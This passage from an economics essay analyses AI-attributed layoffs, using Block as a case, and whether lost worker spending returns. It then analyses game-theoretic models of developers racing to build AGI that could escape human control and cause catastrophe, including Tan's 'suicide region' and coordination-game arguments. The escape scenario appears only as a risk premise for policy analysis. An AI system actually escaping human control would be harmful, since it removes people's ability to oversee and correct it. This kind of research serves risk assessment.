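So far we have assumed that the firm knows what it would save and acts on it. Managers may also cut jobs because other companies are doing so, or because investors welcome the news. A chief executive who keeps staff while competitors cut theirs has to explain why. Cutting along with them is safer, because if it turns out to be a mistake, many others will have made it too. Managers paid partly in shares can also gain if the cuts raise the share price, months before anyone can tell whether software can do the work.

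The most discussed case is Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App. In February 2026 it announced it would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders in a letter that a much smaller team with AI tools could do more and better work (Fortune, 2026). He also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). Managers who believe this prediction have a reason to cut jobs before they have their own evidence that doing so works.

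Block's shares rose more than 23 percent in late trading. SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026) shows that the quarterly results released at the same time were mixed, with earnings per share one cent above analysts' expectations and revenue slightly below. Those results seem too weak to explain such a jump, so investors were probably reacting mainly to the job cuts. They may have welcomed the lower costs without caring whether AI was involved.

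Block had other reasons to cut jobs. *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People* (Small, 2026) reports that its workforce had grown from 3,835 in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, and that its shares had fallen 40 percent since early 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Block had capped its headcount at 12,000 in November 2023, and that Dorsey admitted hiring too many people during the pandemic. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, quotes an analyst who calculated that Block kept 16 cents of each dollar of gross profit, compared with 41 at PayPal and 53 at the Dutch company Adyen. Block had also spent $68.1 million on a staff party in September 2025.

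Aaron Zamost, the company's former head of communications, wrote that some of the cuts looked like ordinary cost management. The examples Gizmodo quotes are a smaller policy team and the end of diversity roles, neither of which sounds like work that a coding tool had taken over. Critics call blaming AI for such cuts "AI-washing", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also warned that some companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that American employers cited AI for about 55,000 of more than a million job cuts announced in 2025, or roughly 5 percent, but that count is based on the reasons employers gave, so it doesn't measure how many jobs software replaced.

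Block's finance chief attributed the staff cuts to advances in AI over the previous year and a half (Estrada, 2026, *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). In August, Dorsey said that the company was developing and releasing products faster with nearly half its staff gone (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Overstaffing and AI could both explain the cuts, since a company with too many employees can also find that AI lets it manage with even fewer.

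The results since then have been good, though it isn't clear how much the cuts contributed. Gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 22 percent higher than a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) reports that adjusted operating income rose 92 percent to $923 million, and credits lending through Cash App for almost all of the increase. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) reports that spending on product development fell 11 percent to $636 million. That saved nearly $80 million, while operating income rose by about $440 million. At that rate, the saving would take more than six quarters to cover the $495 million restructuring cost, although savings in other departments would help cover it sooner.

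A company that had cut too many jobs would probably hire some people back. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reported that about four of the 4,000 people laid off had returned within weeks, one of whom said the company had blamed the layoff on a clerical error. That is too few to count as a reversal. So far, Block is better evidence that investors reward job cuts presented as AI-driven than that the cuts were a mistake.

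### When losses correct the mistake

Poor returns from AI may just be a result of experimentation. Nobody knows in advance which jobs software can do, so some firms have to try, and those that get it wrong lose money and change course. Other firms can learn from these failures for free. There may even be too little experimentation, because the firm that runs an experiment pays for all of it and gets only part of the benefit.

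This reply works when the firm notices its mistake, bears the cost and can undo it. A shop whose chatbot drives customers away loses sales and can hire people again. Cuts made to impress investors should mostly meet these conditions, since a share price can't stay high forever if the expected savings are never made.

The correction can still be slow. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research from 2026 on two reasons firms can misjudge AI, which are that it can erode its users' skills and that firms can measure its effect on productivity wrongly. They also describe investment in automation as largely irreversible. By the time managers notice the mistake, the employees who knew how to do the work may have found other jobs. And if every shop in town has switched to the same bad chatbot, customers have nowhere better to go, so no single shop loses sales.

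Losses can't correct the other distortions, because the firm doesn't lose money from them. In the tax example it saves $4,800 a year for as long as the machine runs, and the welder's employer saves $15 a day. More experience with the machines would only make these firms more confident in their decisions. The clerk's employer also has no reason to regret its timing, because its accounts don't include her year without a proper income or the sales other firms lose when dismissed workers spend less.

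## Would the lost spending come back?

When a firm replaces a worker with software, it pays part of the worker's wages to a software supplier and keeps the rest, so every dollar is still somebody's income. In their model of AI layoffs, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a trap in which firms can nevertheless automate until all of them are worse off, because each firm keeps its own savings while other firms bear most of the loss when its dismissed workers spend less. Their conclusion holds only if that spending stays lost, and the main economic objection is that it would return by other routes.

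### How the money could return

The simplest way for the lost spending to come back is through a firm's owners. If the firm saves $40,000 a year by replacing a bookkeeper, its shareholders might have their houses repainted, and the painters then have that money to spend. If competition forces the firm to cut its prices instead, its customers can spend the difference on something else. The bookkeeper may also find another job, especially if wages fall enough for employers to hire people they couldn't afford before.

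If owners save the money instead, it goes into banks, bonds and shares. With more money available to the same borrowers, interest rates fall. Some families can then afford a mortgage on a new house, and some companies a new warehouse. Saving also becomes less attractive, so people spend more. In theory, rates keep falling until new spending replaces what the workers cut. Central banks speed this up by lowering their own rates when spending is weak.

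In a general equilibrium analysis, all markets, including those for credit and labour, adjust together. The harm a layoff does to other firms may then be only a transfer, like the harm to a baker when a second bakery opens across the road. The baker loses, but customers gain, so economists usually see no reason to tax new bakeries. They call harm that works purely through prices a pecuniary externality.

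### What is lost if nothing goes unsold

In the basic model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, software produces exactly as much as the person it replaces, and firms sell everything they make. When people spend less, the price falls but firms sell as many goods as before, so it isn't obvious what the economy has lost.

Suppose ten equal firms employ 100 workers in total. Each worker makes one crate of goods a day, earns $100 and spends all of it on crates. Other customers spend $5,000 a day on crates whatever happens, and the firms' owners spend their profits on other things. Software can do half of the jobs for $60 a day each, and workers who are replaced find no other work. A firm that replaces one worker saves $40 a day. Spending on crates falls by $100, but the firm loses only a tenth of that, or $10. So every firm replaces half its workers.

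| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on crates | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Price of a crate | $150 | $100 |
| Wages | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Software | $0 | $3,000 |
| Profits | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Crates that dismissed workers buy | 33.3 | 0 |
| Crates that remaining workers buy | 33.3 | 50 |
| Crates that other customers buy | 33.3 | 50 |

Profits fall by 60 percent and the dismissed workers can't buy anything, but the firms still sell 100 crates. The remaining workers and the other customers buy the crates that the dismissed workers used to buy, and they now pay a third less per crate. So the owners and the dismissed workers lose, but not everyone does.

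The economy's real loss is the chips, electricity, programmers' time and other resources that went into the software. These cost $3,000 a day, which is exactly how much profits fall. In return, 50 people are free to do other work. If each found a job that paid $70 a day, the economy would get $3,500 worth of new work for $3,000 worth of software. They would also spend the $70 on crates, and total profits would rise by $500 instead of falling.

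As with the welder's robot, the waste arises because the software costs more than the workers' time is worth elsewhere. Lower spending affects who bears the cost of this waste, because it lowers prices, which moves money from the owners to the remaining customers. If the software cost $5 a day instead of $60, the economy would waste very little, but the dismissed workers would be just as poor.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a related limit in an extension where software produces more per task than a person. They note that their welfare measure, which adds up sums of money, understates what consumers gain from cheaper goods.

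The loss would be much larger if prices didn't fall. At $150 a crate, $10,000 buys only 67 crates, so firms would have a third of their goods left over and would lay off more people, who would then stop buying too. That would be an ordinary slump, in which people go without goods that the economy could have made. The basic model doesn't include slumps, and whether layoffs would cause one depends largely on interest rates.

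### Why it might not return

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer the objection in an appendix to the June 2026 version of their paper. They argue that wealthy owners have already bought the everyday goods they want, so they put extra income into luxuries, savings and assets. Firms that sell to ordinary households can't easily start selling what these owners buy (a maker of cheap cars can't switch to yachts in a year), because their factories, brands and staff suit the products they already make.

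They also consider the case where owners spend their gains in the same industry. In the crate example, replacing a worker removes $100 of spending and saves the owners $40, so $60 would still be missing even if the owners spent the whole saving on crates. But this calculation leaves out the $60 that goes to the software supplier, whose employees and shareholders also buy things.

The argument about luxuries shows that many firms would lose, but not that all would. If spending moves from cheap cars to yachts, yacht builders sell more and hire people. Carmakers and their workers could be much worse off, and they might reasonably want a government to intervene, but this is a conflict between winners and losers, not a case where everyone loses.

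Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also point to research on people who lost their jobs, which found that their earnings fell sharply and stayed low long after the layoff. Their argument requires only that dismissed workers don't recover all of their former income. (If workers ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little.) Wages could fall until replacing people was no longer profitable, but in the crate example the wage would have to fall close to $60, which minimum wages might prevent. These are good reasons to expect lasting harm to workers, but they don't establish what happens to the money the workers no longer earn.

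Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that if interest rates can fall far enough, other people's spending replaces the workers' spending, and there is no case for a corrective tax. But they argue that the loss is real when dismissed workers can't borrow against their future wages, or when rates are already near zero and a central bank can't cut them much further. They present this argument as outside their model, which has no saving or interest rate.

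Interest rates were near zero in many rich countries for years after the 2008 financial crisis, so the condition isn't far-fetched. But the United States didn't look short of spending in autumn 2026. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) gives October unemployment as 4.1 percent and inflation as 3.8 percent, nearly twice the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target. Shortages can also cause inflation, but one wouldn't expect inflation that high if customers were disappearing. Spending could still fall short if AI displaced a tenth of the workforce in two years.

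Workers' inability to borrow is a much more common problem, and Beraja and Zorzi based their case for slower automation on it. It explains why a layoff can hurt a worker more than it helps the owners, but not why the owners would also lose.

### A more cautious abstract

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas were more confident in the June abstract than in the June appendix. In the abstract they wrote that falling wages and the entry of new firms can't eliminate the problem and that only a tax on automation can, but they didn't mention interest rates. In their closing discussion they added that no market force can break the trap. A falling interest rate is a market force, though, and they accept in the appendix that it could.

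In the abstract of the November 2026 revision, they wrote that the mechanism "can survive" in general equilibrium under adjustment frictions, meaning obstacles that keep firms, workers or prices from adapting quickly. This claim is easier to defend because it only describes what can happen under certain conditions. It also makes the size of the obstacles matter much more. If AI displaces people over thirty years rather than three, carmakers have time to retool and most workers have time to retrain, so the same amount of automation may do far less damage.

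### Poorer workers in a growing economy

Automation can make people poorer even in models where every market adjusts. In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and colleagues imagined workers who write software that keeps running after they finish it. As the software accumulates, firms need fewer people to write new software, and wages fall. In this model, the young do all the saving, out of their wages, while the old own the machines and spend what they have. When wages fall, the young save less, companies have less money to invest in buildings and equipment, and later generations can end up poorer than earlier ones. The reply from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describes nearly the reverse problem, in which owners save too much.

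Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), were more concerned with who receives the gains. Everyone can end up better off if the people who gain from AI compensate those who lose, but the market doesn't make them do it. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) describes a more extreme economy, in which computers can do all the work that growth depends on. Output then grows with computing power, and workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Production doesn't collapse even though workers matter less and less as customers.

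*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) quantifies what could happen in the United States by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, yet output grows by 15 percent a year. At that rate, output would grow by a third in just over two years, enough to return total labour income to its old level, though many people would have no wages. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point. Neither scenario is a forecast, but the extreme one shows that mass unemployment can occur without a fall in output.

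### An investor's rebuttal

David George, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the fear of mass job losses as a fantasy in a May 2026 essay. His firm has invested billions of dollars in AI and would suffer if the public turned against it. Lichtenberg points out in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (2026) that this doesn't make George wrong.

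George accuses pessimists of the "lump-of-labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Farm machinery eliminated about a third of American employment in the early twentieth century, and people moved into factories, offices and hospitals. He estimates that the spreadsheet put about 1 million bookkeepers out of work but added about 1.5 million jobs for financial analysts. When something gets cheaper, people often buy so much more of it that they spend more on it in total, a pattern known as the Jevons paradox.

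The accusation is partly true of the layoff model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow dismissed workers to find jobs elsewhere, but they fix the number of tasks in the industry. In the crate example, firms don't make more crates when the price falls from $150 to $100. If customers responded to the lower price by spending more on crates in total, firms would expand and need more people for the half of the work that software can't do.

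George's history is weaker on the speed of the change and on what happened to particular people. Farm workers had decades to move, and many bookkeepers probably never became analysts. Analysts' spending may have replaced theirs, but that wouldn't have helped a shop in a town that lost its bookkeepers.

### Fewer young hires and no wave of unemployment

George could point to several studies that found little effect of AI on total employment, and later evidence, from 2026, mostly agrees. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records from the company ADP through June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement, but it did find a gap among young workers. From November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew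 by about 10 percent in the others. That left the exposed group 19 percent behind, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them.

The gap is largest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than just to help with them, and excluding technology firms doesn't eliminate it. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP data.

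Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who said they wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed. This could be consistent with the ADP figures if young people who fail to get a job exposed to AI take another one,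 perhaps for less money. Much of their spending would then continue.

In a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, cited in Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 95.7 percent of American firms reported that AI had not changed their employment over the previous six months, 2.3 percent said it had increased it, and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. But only about 18 percent of firms used AI. The percentages are also shares of firms, not jobs, so we can't tell from them whether a few large employers cut far more jobs than small ones added.

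Announced layoffs look more dramatic. American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October, according to the monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find work (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these cuts to AI, more than 16 times October's figure, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21 percent of the total, compared with roughly 5 percent in 2025.

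Inland News Today reports, however, that total cuts over the same eleven months were 41 percent lower than a year earlier, and Blumenfeld reports that hiring plans rose 36 percent for the year. Cuts that employers attributed to causes other than AI roughly halved, though some employers may have changed the reason they give. A few large plans can also dominate a month's total, and some run for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut 20 to 30 percent of its product supply staff by 2030, according to CFi.CN.

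Even at face value, the numbers are small relative to the American economy. If all 142,393 people had cut their spending by $70,000 a year and nobody had made up the difference, consumer spending would have fallen by about $10 billion a year, or roughly 5 cents out of every $100. The count leaves out people whom firms never hired, who also have less to spend, but it would have to be many times larger before the loss stood out from ordinary changes in sales.

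### Looking for falling profits

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would expect the trap to show up as falling profits alongside mass layoffs. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, at least until competitors copy it, so a fall would need another explanation. They suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms, whose reports to regulators make their AI use and revenue easier to see.

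Nobody appears to have found this pattern yet, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't claim to have. They wrote in June that displacement hadn't reached the scale or speed at which it would be visible, and that they had identified a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

Block's profits rose after its layoffs, but that isn't evidence against the trap, because a single firm gains by automating whether or not its industry loses. Falling profits wouldn't prove the trap exists either. A recession brings layoffs and lower profits, and a new competitor that uses AI to undercut everyone else can do the same. To prove that the trap exists, researchers would have to show that sales fell because dismissed workers had less to spend.

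The suggested industries may also be the wrong places to look for lost sales, because people who work in a call centre are rarely its customers. If they spent less, the supermarkets, car dealers and landlords near where they live would lose income. A better test would probably compare shops in towns that have lost many call-centre jobs to AI with shops in similar towns that haven't. That would show whether local businesses lost sales, but researchers would still have to trace what the owners and software suppliers did with the money that used to pay wages to know whether other businesses gained those sales.

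## Would developers race towards AI that each expects to do them harm?

A firm that automates after its rivals still saves on wages, but a company that comes second in building AI may gain much less than the first. Many people in the industry expect the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work at least as well as people, to win most of the profits and perhaps a great deal of power. Some of them also warn that AGI could escape human control and kill everyone, whether or not they took part in the race.

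The harm therefore also spreads differently. In the layoff model, each layoff adds a little damage, most of which falls on other firms. In a race to AGI, one developer's mistake could be enough to cause a disaster, and that developer would suffer as much as anyone. Although one would expect this to make developers careful, economists have found conditions under which the size of the disaster makes no difference to what they do.

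The problem can also arise in a milder form, without a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer who delays a model for more testing can lose customers to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

### When a worse disaster changes nothing

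Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either spend 10 to build AGI or hold back. The first to build it gains 100 if it stays under control, and the other gets nothing. There is a 50 percent chance that it escapes control, in which case both developers lose 300, whoever built it. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

If A builds alone, it can expect half of 100, minus half of 300, minus 10, or −110. B can expect −150 even though it builds nothing. The table lists A's result first.

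| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −150, −110 |
| **A builds** | −110, −150 | −135, −135 |

If A is sure that B will build, A expects −135 from building and −150 from not building, so it builds too. Now suppose the disaster would do each of them 3,000 units of harm instead of 300. A's two figures fall to −1,485 and −1,500, and it still does 15 better by building. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision because A suffers it either way. A's choice affects only who gets the prize if things go well. B reasons in the same way, so both build. With the original harm of 300, each expects to lose 135, when both could have had 0.

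If A expected B to hold back, A would hold back too, since 0 is better than −110. The economists who find that developers race regardless have mostly assumed that the rival won't hold back.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the standard starting point for these models. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends it. In the model, each team has a level of capability and gives up some speed for safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy everything the teams value. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the disaster).

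Suppose A is 0.3 ahead of B, on a scale where complete safety would set a developer back by 1, and both know it. If enmity is 1, B would take any risk to win, so A can stay ahead only if its safety is at most 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, B gains by overtaking A only when A's safety is above 0.6, so A can raise its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. By the same reasoning, safety equals the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the danger is greatest when the race is close and enmity is high.

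A reader of *A model of AI development*, an early online discussion of the model, objected that the model leaves out reputation, since a company known for accidents and privacy breaches loses business. That is a fair point about ordinary accidents, but it has less force for a disaster that leaves no customers. A bigger gap is that teams in the model can't stay out of the race. The model can therefore explain why racing makes AI more dangerous, but not whether a team would race if it expected racing to leave it worse off.

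### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes up that question, with two states or companies close to deploying AGI. The chance π that the AGI stays under control rises with the time spent on safety research, so deploying early is dangerous. The prize is *V*, the cost of building is *I*, and a disaster costs each side *D*. If the winner takes everything, a racer prefers going first to coming second whenever

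*V* > *I* / π

and *D* appears nowhere in this condition. But going first has a positive expected value only when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because racers whose prize falls within it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. In the example with A and B, the range runs from 20 to 320, so a prize of 100 is well inside it. If the disaster cost 3,000, the range would run from 20 to 3,020. A worse disaster therefore makes racing a mistake over a wider range of prizes, but doesn't give anyone a reason to stop.

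Fear of AGI can even speed up the race. Suppose A believes its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of staying under control and B's has only 50 percent. Reaching AGI before B then lowers the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 30 to A if it counts a disaster as a loss of 300, and 300 if it counts it as a loss of 3,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The developer most afraid of AGI therefore has the most reason to hurry, provided it also thinks it is the most careful. Every developer in the race can believe this about itself, although at most one can be right.

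Tan's first remedy is to make a racer who deploys an unsafe AGI pay for it. The liability has to be 2*D* for racers to deploy only when doing so benefits the two of them together. In the example, that is 600, which raises the prize needed to trigger deployment from 20 to 620. A liability of *D* would prevent deployments that leave the racer itself worse off, and the second *D* accounts for the harm to its rival. If the racers are companies, the liability would also have to cover harm to everyone else.

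Tan concedes that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin. Nobody could collect the money after an extinction either, so Tan wants developers to deposit it beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Under the formula, they pay only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. A deposit that they were certain to forfeit could be smaller, 300 in the example. An insufficient deposit would still narrow the suicide region, and a sufficient one might be affordable for accidents that people survive, such as a power grid failure.

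The other remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a share of about 48 percent would have the same effect as the liability of 600. But Tan's racers fear losing because the winner could dominate them, and a winner that powerful could also refuse to share the prize.

### Would fewer racers be safer?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous if it arrives. In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for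 them.

Wioletta Dziuda explained why a firm would join such a race in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026): "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would affect the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Developer A reasons the same way when it is sure that B will race. This could explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe while spending billions to win the race, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind the whole industry.

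Giving every firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the industry is above the critical size. When there are few firms, more computing power can make AGI safer because firms use part of it for safety, so limiting it could increase the danger. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, though she also notes that competition often benefits consumers.

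But the case for consolidation depends on how the danger arises. Polborn (2025) had earlier reached nearly the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, players keep increasing a dangerous activity, and all face ruin if they cross a threshold that none of them knows. The danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but additional ones make everybody less reckless, perhaps because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize but faces the same ruin. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. Removing cautious firms from such a race wouldn't help, and could make things worse.

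Coming first isn't always an advantage either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may deploy too early to get ahead, but may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments instead of running their own. Waiting for this reason makes sense only if the firm and the people who run it survive the rival's experiment.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify a race among three developers, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. It estimates that the transition takes 18 months if they race, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 69 months under a common rule, with a chance of about 4 percent.

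Gan separates two reasons developers race. They compete for the prize, and each ignores the risk its speed imposes on the others. If racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the competition first closes over 90 percent of the gap in that chance. The share depends on which reason Gan removes first, and averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the average is 44 percent.

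The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of real companies. Gan chose how strongly developers respond to the prize so that they would race at the assumed speed, so the model can't be evidence that developers race for the prize. It is more useful for comparing remedies. If one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the chance of catastrophe falls much less than under a common rule. If all developers published their findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. But real open-source releases come late and leave things out, and they would also help developers abroad.

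### Racing for two pounds

Hardly anyone has tested these models on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, nearly all in pairs. Each player ran a company in a technological race and chose in every round whether to develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half steps for higher immediate pay. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and players who tied split it.

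Unsafe choices raised the risk that a winner would lose everything earned in the race. For a player who always chose unsafe development, that risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, although Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the prediction, before collecting data, that they would be. After the first round, 56.4 percent of choices were unsafe in the 90 percent group and 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group. Players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either.

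The rules may partly explain why the risk level mattered so little. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win. That move carries a setback risk of 7 percent in one group and 10 percent in the other, but in both it is worth far more than sharing the prize.

The 10 percent group chose unsafe development more often, 64 percent of the time. But the experimenters added this group later, and its members differed in other ways. About 69 percent were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant in the regressions, which control for nationality and other characteristics.

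The evidence for the finding in the title is weak. It comes from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after the registered predictions had failed. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. That result only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and misses it in another (p = 0.113). The pattern reversed after a player's own unsafe move, when players who were ahead tended to stay unsafe.

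Copying is better supported. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice roughly doubled after the opponent had made one, although the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the experimenters had registered. This pattern doesn't prove that one player's move caused the other's, since both moves depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

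The experiment also doesn't test the claim that a shared disaster doesn't affect the decision, because a setback hurt only the winner who suffered it. Every player had a rival, so there is no comparison group without competition. A version in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would be closer to the theory and not much harder to run.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

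*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that for people who take the danger of AGI seriously, the race to build it is a coordination game, which trust could solve. In a prisoner's dilemma, the usual description of the race, each side wants to build AGI even if the other holds back. But someone who thinks AGI would probably escape their control would not want to build it if the other side held back, because winning would most likely mean causing a disaster.

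The essay gives a condition for this. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss in a disaster, and *p* the probability that the winner loses control. Building alone is worse than nobody building when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a coordination game once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, have both put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more.

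The example with A and B also includes a cost of building, and it takes the form of four different games in turn as the chance of disaster rises.

| Chance of disaster | A's best choice if B holds back | A's best choice if B builds | What kind of game it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 11% | Build | Build | Both gain from racing |
| About 11% to 22.5% | Build | Build | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 22.5% to 80% | Hold back | Build | Coordination game |
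| Above 80% | Hold back | Hold back | Nobody races |

The objection is right for anyone nearly certain of disaster, but wrong between 11 and 22.5 percent, where both developers expect to lose by racing and each would still build even if the other stopped. Between 22.5 and 80 percent, they race only if they don't trust each other. If holding back is a real option, Tan's suicide region is always of this last kind, because by definition a racer inside it would do better if nobody deployed.

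Tan avoids this conclusion by treating the rival's acceleration as given. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model from RAND, an American research institute, in which Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon let both sides choose whether to race at all. In that model, restraint becomes stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan explains that the RAND model describes the decision before a race begins, while the suicide region describes a race already under way. The distinction is sensible, but a race that has begun can still stop, and A needs to know whether the rival would stop too.

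A doesn't need to be very confident that B will hold back. In the original example, holding back is the better choice if A sees more than a 12 percent chance that B will do the same. If the harm from the disaster is set at 3,000, a chance of about 1 percent is enough. The size of the disaster therefore stops affecting A's choice only when A is practically certain that B will build. This casts doubt on Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI accident, would do little to slow the race. It wouldn't slow racers who were sure of each other's intentions, but it could matter a great deal to racers with some doubt.

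A developer's certainty about a rival can also be out of date. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how the physicist Edward Teller calculated in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but physicists went on worrying until the first test in July 1945. One reason for building the bomb was the fear that Germany was building one, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

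### What makes trust harder

The 12 percent threshold is harder to reach than it looks, because "holding back" means that B never builds, not just that it waits a year. If A has nine rivals, any of which could cause the disaster alone, each must be about 79 percent likely to hold back for there to be a 12 percent chance that all of them will.

Losing may also be worse than getting nothing. Hunter Ash, whom the essay quotes, argues that a country without AGI couldn't retaliate against one that had it, and so couldn't deter it as nuclear powers deter each other. The essay's payoffs allow for this by making defeat as bad as victory is good. This increases the harm to a developer that trusts its rival to hold back and is wrong, though the game is still a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer who puts the chance of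 disaster at 20 percent should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do so. At 10 percent, it would have to be certain that its rival would hold back. The essay calls an agreement feasible from 10 percent upward, which is true only in the sense that an agreement would hold if each side trusted the other completely.

Some people may also value winning more than the essay assumes. One reader points out that superintelligent AI could allow an ageing executive to live more or less indefinitely. If winning is as good as a disaster is bad, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of disaster reaches 50 percent.

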